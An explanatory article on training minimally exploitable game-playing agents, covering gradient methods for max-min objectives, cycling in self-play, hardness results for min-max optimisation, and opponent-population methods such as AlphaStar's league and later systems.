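Garnelo and colleagues warn that standard gradient methods may not converge on the max-min objective, even in very simple settings. Gradient ascent would look for a least exploitable agent by computing the agent's worst-case payoff, f(v), and adjusting the network's weights in the direction that raises it fastest. This is hard partly because computing f takes a lot of computation, and partly because of the shape of the payoff function and what happens when two players learn at once.

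### Every evaluation needs a best response

We can estimate φ(v, w) for two given agents by having them play enough games, but to compute f(v) we need to find the opponent that does best against v. In a small matrix game we can check every pure reply. In a larger game we have to train that opponent, which, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, means solving an entire reinforcement learning problem. That opponent may no longer be a best response once v changes.

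Exact best responses can be computed in games of moderate size. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exploitability in under two minutes for games with up to 27 million information states (an information state is everything a player has seen and done before a decision). That is fast enough to test a finished agent but too slow for training, because a million updates with a two-minute evaluation each would take nearly four years.

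An approximate best response takes less compute than an exact one, but any error overestimates the agent's worst-case payoff, f(v). Since f(v) is the minimum over all opponents, the payoff against any particular opponent is at least f(v). A poorly trained opponent therefore makes the agent look less exploitable than it is. If a developer keeps the agent with the best measured worst case, the choice favours agents whose weaknesses the trained opponents did not learn to exploit.

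### The gradient of a minimum

Suppose that we do have an exact best response ŵ to v. The gradient of f is then surprisingly simple:

∇f(v) = ∇ᵥ φ(v, ŵ), with ŵ held fixed

The developer can hold the best response to v, the opponent ŵ, fixed and improve v against it. This rule is called the envelope theorem in economics and Danskin's theorem in optimisation. It works for small changes in v, even though the best response can depend on v. If there are finitely many opponents and ŵ is strictly the best of them, it stays the best after a small enough change in v. If the opponents vary continuously, ŵ may shift slightly, but this has no first-order effect on v's payoff because ŵ already minimises it.

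The formula requires a payoff that is differentiable in v and an opponent that is the best response overall, not just better than its close neighbours. The best response must also be unique, because f can have a kink and no gradient where two opponents tie. Garnelo and colleagues note that the formula holds "almost everywhere", but the exceptions matter because the least exploitable strategy is often at a kink.

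The rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes shows what goes wrong. The worst-case payoff there is the smallest of p − 2s, s − r and 2r − p. At the uniform mixture, the best reply is rock, and the gradient against rock moves probability from scissors to the other two moves, mostly to paper. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the direction is (1/3, 4/3, −5/3). The result depends on how far we go:

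| Step size | Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff against rock | Payoff against paper | Payoff against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.37, 0.47, 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

With a step of 0.2, the player becomes more exploitable than at the start, because the best reply changes from rock to paper during the step. The best step is 0.05, where rock and paper tie as best replies. From there, following the gradient against rock lowers the payoff against paper, and vice versa, so neither gradient alone can raise the worst-case payoff further.

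Suppose the opponent plays rock with probability 3/8 and paper with probability 5/8. The gradient against this mixture points towards (¼, ½, ¼), the least exploitable strategy. Training against a suitable mixture of opponents therefore gets past the kink, but the developer has to find that mixture first.

When the player adjusts probabilities directly, as here, f is the minimum of several linear functions and therefore concave, so gradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate will still reach the maximum. That guarantee no longer holds when the player adjusts the weights of a network.

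### When both players learn at once

A developer can avoid computing best responses by training the opponent alongside the agent. In this procedure, called gradient descent-ascent, the agent takes gradient steps to raise φ and the opponent takes gradient steps to lower it.

Matching pennies is a good test case. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The expected payoff is then

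φ(x, y) = xy

and the equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose at random. The gradient for the first player is y and the gradient for the second is x, so a step of size η gives

- new x = x + ηy
- new y = y − ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps as they were at the start. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this example to explain why it is hard to train an image generator against a second network that tries to spot its fakes.

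A smaller step size only delays the problem. At η = 0.01, the distance from the equilibrium still grows by half a percent in 100 steps. If x and y are unbounded, the players diverge at any learning rate, as *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes. In matching pennies, x and y must stay between −1 and 1, so the players end up switching between always playing heads and always playing tails. These are the most exploitable strategies in the game, because the exploitability of x is |x|.

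The players circle the equilibrium because each one's best direction depends on where the other is. If y is positive, the first player gains by raising x. Once x is positive, the second player gains by lowering y, and once y is negative, the first player gains by lowering x. Each gradient step follows a straight line tangent to the circle, so it lands slightly further from the equilibrium.

If the players take turns, with the second player responding to the first player's new x, they don't drift away from the equilibrium, but they don't reach it either. They stay on an ellipse around it because x² + y² + ηxy never changes. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds more generally that in bilinear games, where the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, plain gradient steps diverge if the players move simultaneously and reach a limit cycle if they alternate.

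### Self-play in the disc game

Self-play has only one learner, but it can go round in circles too. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which an agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This payoff is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v to w. Three agents at equal distances from the centre, spaced a third of a turn apart, beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The agent at the centre ties with every agent.

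Let the disc have radius 1. The worst opponent for an agent v is on the edge, a quarter turn away, and gives v a payoff of −|v|. An agent's exploitability is therefore its distance from the centre.

In self-play, the agent improves against a frozen copy of itself. The gradient of φ(v, w) with respect to v is (w₂, −w₁), which becomes (v₂, −v₁) when w = v. This is perpendicular to v, so a step of size η multiplies the agent's distance from the centre by √(1 + η²), as in matching pennies. Exploitability grows by the same factor.

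Suppose the agent starts with an exploitability of 0.2 and uses η = 0.1. Its exploitability rises to 0.33 after 100 steps and to 1, at the edge, after 324. Yet every new agent beats the one before it, by η|v|², so a developer who tested each agent only against its predecessor would see only wins. Comparing agents further apart reveals the cycle. The agent completes a full turn about every 63 steps, so the first 31 successors beat the original agent and the 32nd loses to it.

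Training for longer against each copy makes things worse. A full best response to any agent other than the centre is on the edge, a quarter turn further round. Exploitability therefore jumps to 1 immediately, and the fifth best response is the same as the first. In rock-paper-scissors, the best responses similarly cycle from rock to paper to scissors. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play can also produce policies that are as exploitable as possible in games with hidden information.

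### Why self-play works in transitive games

If ratings alone determine the results, these cycles cannot occur. When φ(v, w) = R(v) − R(w), where R is the rating, the gradient with respect to v is ∇R(v) for every opponent, including a copy of v. Self-play is then gradient ascent on the rating.

In games that follow an Elo-like curve, the gradients all point in the same direction but differ in size. Under Elo's formula, their size is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that v wins. This is ¼ when the players are equal and about 0.01 when v wins 99% of the time, so an evenly matched opponent gives a signal about 25 times as strong. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that self-play suits such games because the opponent improves along with the agent.

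In the disc game, by contrast, the gradients against two opponents on opposite sides of the centre are exact opposites, so they cancel and an agent that trains equally against both learns nothing. A developer working on a non-transitive game therefore has to choose training opponents with some care.

### Averaging and looking ahead

One way to fix the cycling in games like matching pennies is to average the strategies over time, as the no-regret proof of the minimax theorem does. If x and y circle the equilibrium on an ellipse, their averages approach it, and Gidel and colleagues show that the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a 1/T rate for bilinear games with an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets. But if the players update simultaneously and x and y are unconstrained,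 x and y spiral outwards so fast that their averages diverge too.

The extragradient method changes the steps themselves. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then goes back and applies that gradient from the original position. For φ(x, y) = xy this gives

- new x = (1 − η²)x + ηy
- new y = (1 − η²)y − ηx

and multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 the players' distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps is 0.61 times what it was, compared with 1.64 times for plain gradient steps. Looking ahead helps because each player responds to where the other is about to be. Nesterov's momentum, a common way of speeding up ordinary minimisation, does not converge on this example.

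The extragradient method computes two gradients for every update. Optimistic gradient steps need only one new gradient because they use the previous one to predict the next. According to Daskalakis and Panageas, the latest pair of strategies under these steps converges to an equilibrium without averaging if the payoff is concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the minimising player's. They extend the result to players with constrained strategies by using an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, the family of methods that includes Freund and Schapire's algorithm.

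These guarantees depend on the shape of the payoff. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2021) finds that when the payoff lacks the required shape, a wide class of methods can converge to sets of points that contain no solution.

### What changes when the strategies are networks

A payoff is linear in the probabilities of a mixture, but it is generally neither concave nor convex in the weights of a network, so an equilibrium in single strategies may not exist. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example in which two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and the second player wins (x − y)² from the first. We can think of this as hide-and-seek, with the first player as the seeker. The seeker's least exploitable choice is x = ½, which never loses more than ¼. But the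 hider would answer it with 0 or 1, and the seeker would then want to move there too, so no pair of single choices is stable and the hider has to mix 0 and 1.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for payoffs of this general kind, it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate equilibrium in single strategies exists. Researchers therefore look for local solutions, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If δ is very small compared with ε, every pair of strategies qualifies, because the payoff cannot change by ε over such a short distance. If δ is as large as the whole strategy set, a solution may not exist. For a range of δ between these extremes, a local solution always exists but isn't trivial. Finding one is equivalent to finding a point where gradient descent-ascent would approximately come to rest.

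A local solution can still be exploitable. Suppose a player's payoff is its rating minus its opponent's, and that the rating as a function of the weights has two peaks, one of height 1 and one of height 3. If both players are on the lower peak, neither can gain by a small change to its weights, so they are at a local solution. An opponent on the higher peak would still win 2 from either of them.

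### How hard is it to find a local solution?

Local solutions are easy to find in problems with a single player. For any smooth function, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of a stationary point, where no small change helps to first order. Results from 2026 show that two-player problems are harder, as researchers had long suspected.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, consider players who each choose d numbers between 0 and 1. An algorithm may ask for the payoff and its gradient at any point, and may compute for as long as it likes between questions. They prove that some smooth payoffs force every such algorithm to ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with d, even if the required accuracy is only moderate. The table compares this with easier cases, where "well-behaved"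 means concave for a player who maximises the payoff and convex for a player who minimises it:

| Smooth payoff | What an algorithm can look for | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One player, any shape | Stationary point | About 1/ε² |
| Well-behaved for both players | Global solution | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Well-behaved for one player | Local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Well-behaved for neither | Local solution | Exponential in d in the worst case |

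The envelope gradient requires computing best responses, which is easy if the payoff is well-behaved for the opponent. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the third case in the table. Networks generally belong in the last row.

The other hardness results apply even if the algorithm has a full description of the payoff function. They use a complexity class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, the algorithm gets a description of an enormous graph made up of separate paths and loops, along with one end of a path, and must find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, where the players' interests aren't strictly opposed, is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

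Daskalakis and colleagues showed that finding a local solution is also as hard as any problem in PPAD, but their proof needed constraints under which one player's choice limits the other's. The proof therefore did not cover two agents in a game, which choose their weights independently. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the result to players who choose independently. So no algorithm can find local solutions in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

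These are worst-case results, and the payoff of a poker-playing network may not resemble the functions in the proofs, which encode logic circuits. But Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently reached a similar result. It leaves open whether a coarse approximation, whose error stays fixed as the problem grows, might be easier to find.

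Reaching high accuracy takes many evaluations even when each player controls a single number. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that any deterministic algorithm for this setting needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case to reach accuracy ε, so each additional decimal place multiplies the bound by about 3.2.

Optimisation can cycle when there are two players with opposite goals, but not when there is only one. When one player minimises a function, every improvement lowers it, so the path can never return to an earlier point. With two players, one player's improvement raises the payoff and the other's lowers it, so a sequence of improvements can end where it began. Bernasconi and Castiglioni describe gradient descent-ascent as a search for a fixed point with no potential function, meaning that no single quantity improves at every step.

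### What the hardness results imply for self-play

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) contains the result most directly relevant to self-play. It studies local solutions in which both players use the same strategy, assuming an antisymmetric payoff, as in a symmetric zero-sum game. Such a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic payoffs.

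Suppose that both players start from the same strategy and run the same deterministic learning algorithm. By antisymmetry they receive the same gradient at every step, so they make the same updates and remain identical. Any local solution they converge to must therefore be symmetric. This means that no algorithm of this kind can be guaranteed to converge in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. The result applies to optimistic and extragradient steps as well as plain gradient steps.

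The payoff that Anagnostides and colleagues use in their proof has two parts. One is a difference of ratings, where each rating is a quadratic function of the strategy. The other is bilinear and antisymmetric, like the payoff of the disc game. Each part is manageable alone, because gradient ascent finds a local peak of the rating and linear programming solves the bilinear part. The problem becomes hard when the two are combined, as they seem to be in most real games.

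### When linear programming gives the exact answer

For a small matrix game, none of these obstacles matters. Linear programming is a method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and it can find the least exploitable mixture directly. For the game with unequal stakes, the programme is to choose r, p, s and t so that t is as large as possible, subject to

- p − 2s ≥ t (the payoff against rock)
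- s − r ≥ t (the payoff against paper)
- 2r − p ≥ t (the payoff against scissors)
- r + p + s = 1, with none of the three below 0

For a given mixture, the largest t that satisfies these constraints is the worst-case payoff. The constraints cover every pure reply, so there is no need to train a best response. The kinks in f are points where several constraints hold with equality. The solution is again (¼, ½, ¼), with t = 0.

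The earlier proof that no mixture does better multiplied the three payoffs by 1, 2 and 1 and added them. Dividing these multipliers by their total gives ¼, ½ and ¼, which is the opponent's optimal mixture. Multipliers that prove a solution optimal always form an optimal mixture for the opponent when scaled this way, so linear programming solves the game for both players.

If the game is symmetric, we already know its value is zero, so we can leave out t. Balduzzi and colleagues use this for populations of trained agents, where an equilibrium mixture is any mixture whose payoff against every member of the population is at least zero.

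The linear programme for the max-min objective is hard to solve directly because of its size. It has one variable for each of the player's pure strategies and one constraint for each of the opponent's. A pure strategy specifies what to do in every information state, so a player with 100 information states and two moves at each has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies, or about 10³⁰. The five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied have between 6 and 27 million information states, even though they include versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex with hidden moves.

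If players have perfect recall, developers can use a more compact linear programme with one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves. It grows in proportion to the game tree instead of exponentially, which makes it practical for some games with hidden information, but the tree for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is far too large. Developers can still apply linear programming to the agents they have already trained. The payoff table for 40 agents has only 1,600 entries, but the guarantee that the solution can't be exploited covers only those agents and mixtures of them.

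## What happens when a fixed set of opponents stands in for all of them?

Linear programming can find the best mixture of 40 trained agents because it ignores every agent outside the set. Garnelo and colleagues make the same simplification during training. They replace the space of all opponents with a finite population P, whose members no longer learn, and look for

max over v of f_P(v), where f_P(v) = min over w in P of φ(v, w)

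This objective is much easier to optimize. If P has 40 members, the developer has the agent play all of them, finds the one that does best against it, and takes a gradient step against that opponent. This is the same envelope gradient, except that the best response comes from a list instead of a training run. Kinks and local peaks remain, but cycling is no longer a problem because only the agent is learning.

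### Why a fixed set overrates agents

A fixed set of opponents, like a poorly trained opponent, can make an agent look less exploitable than it is but never more exploitable, so f_P(v) ≥ f(v) for every agent.

Suppose P contains only "always rock" and "always paper". A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s earns p − s against rock and s − r against paper. The best strategy against this set is (0, 2/3, 1/3):

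| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case in P | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Uniform mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

No strategy scores higher, because the payoff against rock plus twice the payoff against paper is p + s − 2r = 1 − 3r, which is at most 1. The two payoffs therefore can't both exceed 1/3.

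Training against this set replaces an unexploitable strategy with one that loses an average of 2/3 per game to scissors. The new strategy's score is 1 higher than its true worst-case payoff, and no strategy has a larger error against this P. Maximising f_P rewards an agent for avoiding the weaknesses that P can exploit, even if doing so creates other weaknesses.

Nothing inside the set reveals the problem. Rock simply looks worse than paper until scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated could always be part of a cycle the developer has only partly observed.

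Adding more opponents to P doesn't necessarily help. If P already contains rock and paper, adding a thousand agents that all behave like mixtures of the two changes nothing, because a mixture never does better than the best of its components.

A single strong opponent can be even less useful. If P contains only an opponent that plays uniformly, which is unexploitable, every strategy scores 0 and the gradient is zero everywhere, so the learner gets no training signal. Replacing the uniform opponent with three opponents, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, makes f_P equal to f. The learner is then scored on its worst result instead of an average in which gains and losses cancel.

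### Which opponents are enough?

Let v_P be the agent with the highest score against P, and let v* be the least exploitable agent. Suppose P contains an opponent whose payoff against v_P is within ε of the best possible. Then

f(v_P) ≥ f_P(v_P) − ε ≥ f_P(v*) − ε ≥ f(v*) − ε

The first inequality is the assumption about P. The second holds because v_P has the highest score against P, and the third because an agent's score against P is never lower than its score against the full set of opponents. So v_P is at most ε more exploitable than v*.

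So P needs a near-best response only to the agent that training produces. But the developer doesn't know in advance which agent that will be, so P should contain a near-best response to every agent that training might produce. Garnelo and colleagues require this stronger condition, and describe the quality of P as the distance between the functions f_P and f.

In the disc game, where an agent's exploitability is its distance from the centre, a few opponents can be enough to find the least exploitable agent. If P consists of k opponents spaced equally around the edge, one of them is within 180°/k of the best reply to any agent v, which is also on the edge. That opponent wins at least |v| cos(180°/k) against v. An agent's worst loss against P is therefore at least half of its exploitability with three opponents, and at least 96% of it with twelve. Three are enough to make the centre the only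 agent with a score of 0, so maximising f_P finds the least exploitable agent. But a thousand opponents within an arc shorter than half the edge are not enough, because some agent on the edge beats them all and is still as exploitable as possible.

### Effective diversity

Counting opponents is therefore a poor way to judge a set. Measuring how differently they behave has its own problem, since there are many different ways to play badly. Balduzzi and colleagues instead define effective diversity, which counts only differences between good agents that affect who wins. Let pᵢ be the probability of agent wᵢ in the equilibrium mixture of the population. The effective diversity is

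d(P) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(0, φ(wᵢ, wⱼ))

The formula adds up the wins and ignores the losses. Without that step the total would always be zero, because φ is antisymmetric.

For rock, paper and scissors, each ordered pair of agents has weight 1/9 and three pairs are wins, so the effective diversity is 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change this, because the two copies together have the same weight as the original one. For three evenly spaced agents at distance ρ from the centre of the disc game, the effective diversity is about 0.29ρ². Any such trio can be mixed to give an exploitability of zero, but trios further from the centre win more from an opponent who plays badly.

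If the set contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium always plays paper, so the effective diversity is 0. It is also 0 in a transitive game with one best agent, where varied opponents aren't needed. A low value can therefore mean either that the game is simple or that the set is missing a strategy, such as scissors.

### Letting agents train one another

Developers often have no suitable population to start with, so the agents being trained must serve as each other's opponents. Unlike the members of a fixed P, these opponents all keep changing. If every agent trains against all the others, they have the same objective and may all end up with the same strategy. Garnelo and colleagues tried to prevent this with interaction graphs, which specify how much each agent learns from games against each of the others. The connections can be one-way, so one agent may train to beat another that isn't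 training to beat it.

They compared nine graphs:

| Graph | Whom an agent trains against |
|---|---|
| All-to-all | Every agent, including itself |
| Self-play | A past version of itself |
| Cycle | The next agent in a ring |
| Hierarchical cycle | The next agent in a ring, except for one extra agent that trains against everyone |
| PSRO | Every agent with a lower number |
| Play better | Agents it is losing to |
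| Play worse | Agents it is beating |
| Play worse and self | Agents it is beating, and itself |
| Rectified Nash | Agents it is beating, if it is in the equilibrium mixture; otherwise itself |

The last four graphs change during training as the results change. The PSRO graph imitates policy-space response oracles, a method that grows a population by adding best responses, except that all the agents train at once.

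Two of the test games were versions of rock-paper-scissors in which an agent chooses a point on a plane. In the first, three peaks represent the three moves, and an agent nearer the top of the rock peak plays a stronger rock that beats weaker ones. The second has seven peaks. The third game was Colonel Blotto with 100 tokens and seven areas. For each graph, Garnelo and colleagues trained 15 populations of four agents and kept the ten with the highest effective diversity.

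They scored these populations by their equilibrium payoff against other populations, known as relative population performance. More diverse populations tended to score higher. In the rock-paper-scissors games, where the equilibrium strategies are known, diverse evaluators also gave scores closer to the ground truth than less diverse ones did. The difference was larger with seven peaks than with three.

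One-way cycles encouraged agents to specialise, while symmetric connections tended to make them converge on one strategy. The hierarchical cycle worked well in rock-paper-scissors, whose structure it resembles, but less well in Blotto. The graphs that adapted to the results did reasonably well in both games.

Garnelo and colleagues also concluded that agents become less exploitable when they train against opponents that beat them, and better at exploiting others when they train against opponents they beat. The disc game shows why this might happen. When an agent v takes a small gradient step of size η against w, its squared distance from the centre changes by approximately 2ηφ(v, w). So v moves inwards and becomes less exploitable if w beats it, and moves outwards if it beats w. Balduzzi and colleagues prefer the outward movement because they want a population that can exploit many kinds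 of opponent, not just one safe agent.

### The StarCraft experiment

StarCraft II was a harder test. Garnelo and colleagues trained four-agent populations for 3 billion steps on one map, using only Protoss, one of the game's three races. The test opponents were simple agents that followed various preset strategies.

| Graph | Average win rate of best agent | Unit types used | Diversity of units |
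|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Hierarchical cycle | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified Nash | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The last column, which is not effective diversity, compares how often the two most similar agents in the population build each of 19 unit types. By this measure, self-play produced at least two agents that used almost the same units.

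All-to-all came first here, although it had led to uniform agents in the small games. The cycle explored more unit types than self-play but won far fewer games, so variety alone didn't make agents stronger. Rectified Nash collapsed onto a single agent and did not recover.

The table reports average win rates because every population had a worst-case win rate of zero against the whole test set, even if it could mix its agents. For each population, there was therefore at least one test opponent that none of its four agents ever beat. All five graphs tied at the lowest possible score on the worst-case criterion that motivated the experiment. The table instead ranks them by their win rate against an opponent drawn uniformly from the test set.

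### How AlphaStar chose its opponents

AlphaStar's developers had already faced this difference between average and worst-case results. One remedy for the forgetting seen in self-play is fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against a uniform mixture of all earlier versions. But Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that this wasted many games on opponents the agent already beat almost every time. They introduced prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses an opponent B with probability

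g(x_B) / Σ_C g(x_C)

where x_B is the agent's current win rate against B and the sum includes every available opponent. The usual choice is g(x) = (1 − x)ᵐ, which favours opponents that beat the agent. The exponent m determines how strongly it does so. For weaker learners there is an alternative, g(x) = x(1 − x), which favours even matches. With three opponents, the rules choose as follows:

| Agent's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | (1 − x)¹⁰ | x(1 − x) |
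|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 0.3% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 99.7% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe the first rule as a smooth approximation of max-min optimisation. The mathematics is short. Training against opponents in proportion to (1 − x)ᵐ moves the agent in the direction that most quickly reduces

Σ_C (1 − x_C)ᵐ⁺¹

because the derivative of each term contains the factor (1 − x_C)ᵐ. When m is 0, this is the sum of the loss rates, so the agent improves its average result. As m grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, and the objective approaches f_P.

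This matters most when a rare opponent exploits a serious weakness. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 earlier players but always loses to the hundredth. Uniform sampling assigns 1% of training games to the hundredth player, whereas PFSP with m = 2 assigns about half.

### The league and its exploiters

PFSP can choose only from opponents that already exist. To supply new ones, Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, and the league eventually contained almost 900 players. There were three kinds of agent:

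- Main agents, one for each race, played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against the whole league through PFSP. The remaining 15% were against earlier main players that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, trained only against main agents. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time on earlier, usually weaker, versions. It joined the league after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then restarted from a network trained on human games.
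- League exploiters, two for each race, looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league. They had a 25% chance of restarting whenever they added a player.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing that player's flaws instead of trying to win against everyone. An exploiter can be easy to beat and still be valuable in P if it is a near-best response to the current main agent.

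To test the design, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues in which both sides played Protoss on one map:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both measures, especially relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues treat as a measure of exploitability. Relative population performance is the win rate that a league's best mixture can guarantee against another finite population, so it too can overstate what the mixture would guarantee against every opponent.

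A separate comparison measured the effect of PFSP without exploiters. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate against past versions averaged only 46%. PFSP alone raised that win rate to 70% but lowered the rating to 1,273. Splitting the games equally between the two gave a rating of 1,540 and an average lowest win rate of 71%. Uniform fictitious self-play had the lowest rating, 1,143.

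The exploiters also made the league much less transitive. If we count only win rates of at least 70%, Protoss players formed about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. Without exploiters, the league would have looked almost transitive to its developers, much as rock-paper-scissors does when P contains only rock and paper.

Main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also improved against separate agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies. But exploiters would also win less if they had become worse at finding weaknesses, and P would then increasingly overrate the main agents.

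### Later leagues

Researchers who built on AlphaStar found evidence for the less favourable explanation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent late in training, and argues for a different use of the computation that went into training them. Its own league had one main agent and eight exploiters. The exploiters continued training, which kept them competitive over 57 days and nearly 26 million matches.

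Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They also found published games in which human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with defensive buildings. An exploiter that starts from a network trained on human games and explores freely may have little chance of discovering a strategy that beats a strong main agent.

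The ROA-Star system keeps exploiters like AlphaStar's and adds new ones, each assigned a particular opening. Some of the new exploiters use openings with which the main agent often wins, start from its latest weights, and look for small errors in how it plays them. Others use openings that the main agent executes badly, because these might lead to strategies it has never faced. Each new exploiter keeps its opening until it restarts. The agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building and to send out scouts.

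Huang and colleagues trained both systems for ten days with the same computing resources and tested the two main agents against all the players from both leagues:

| Measure | AlphaStar, rebuilt | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst-case win rate of main agent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The rebuilt AlphaStar had an average win rate of 70%, but one opponent beat it 99% of the time. ROA-Star's 44% also comes from a finite set of opponents, including some from its own training. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professional players each played 20 games against it and tried to find its weaknesses. It led early on, but its win rate fell as the players learned, and it finished with two 10–10 ties and a 12–8 win.

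More recent projects often combine past versions of the learner with a fixed set of outside opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent races its own earlier versions 75% of the time and opponents from a fixed league of 20 policies the rest of the time. Four of those policies learned only to minimise lap times, so they take risks that the learner's past versions might not.

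Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, tested how much the balance between fixed opponents and copies of the learner matters in Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands. The training programme added a copy of the learner to the pool every 10,000 games, so copies gradually outnumbered the 30 fixed opponents. One training recipe countered this by reserving at least 40% of opponent choices for the fixed group. Its agents were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average. Each recipe had only two training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, the results illustrate how an agent can look strong or weak depending on which finite set of opponents its developer uses to judge it. In 15% of the trios from those 20 agents,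 the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

*Alpha-Kitten* also shows that PFSP can't make up for a lack of strong opponents in the pool by changing the sampling probabilities. The matchmaking rule favoured even matches, yet near the end of training the learners in one set of runs were winning between 66% and 82% of their games. Moving first gave them an advantage, but most of the pool was also too weak.

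### Testing on adversaries trained afterwards

A stricter test is to freeze the agent and train new opponents to beat it. Earlier researchers tried to repair a vulnerable agent by training it against one such adversary. The agent learned to resist that adversary, but repeating the attack produced another that beat it.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more adversaries would help. They trained one main agent against n opponents, alternating between updating the agent and updating the opponents. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the agent had trained. In most experiments, they trained five main agents and attacked each with three adversaries.

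In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by hitting each other with beams of light. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat an agent trained by self-play. Training against more opponents generally raised this number, and 80 opponents almost doubled it, although the results were noisy. But the adversaries still won on average if they kept training. Every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so training with 80 opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play. The adversaries succeeded with at most 2.5% of the steps used to train the defence.

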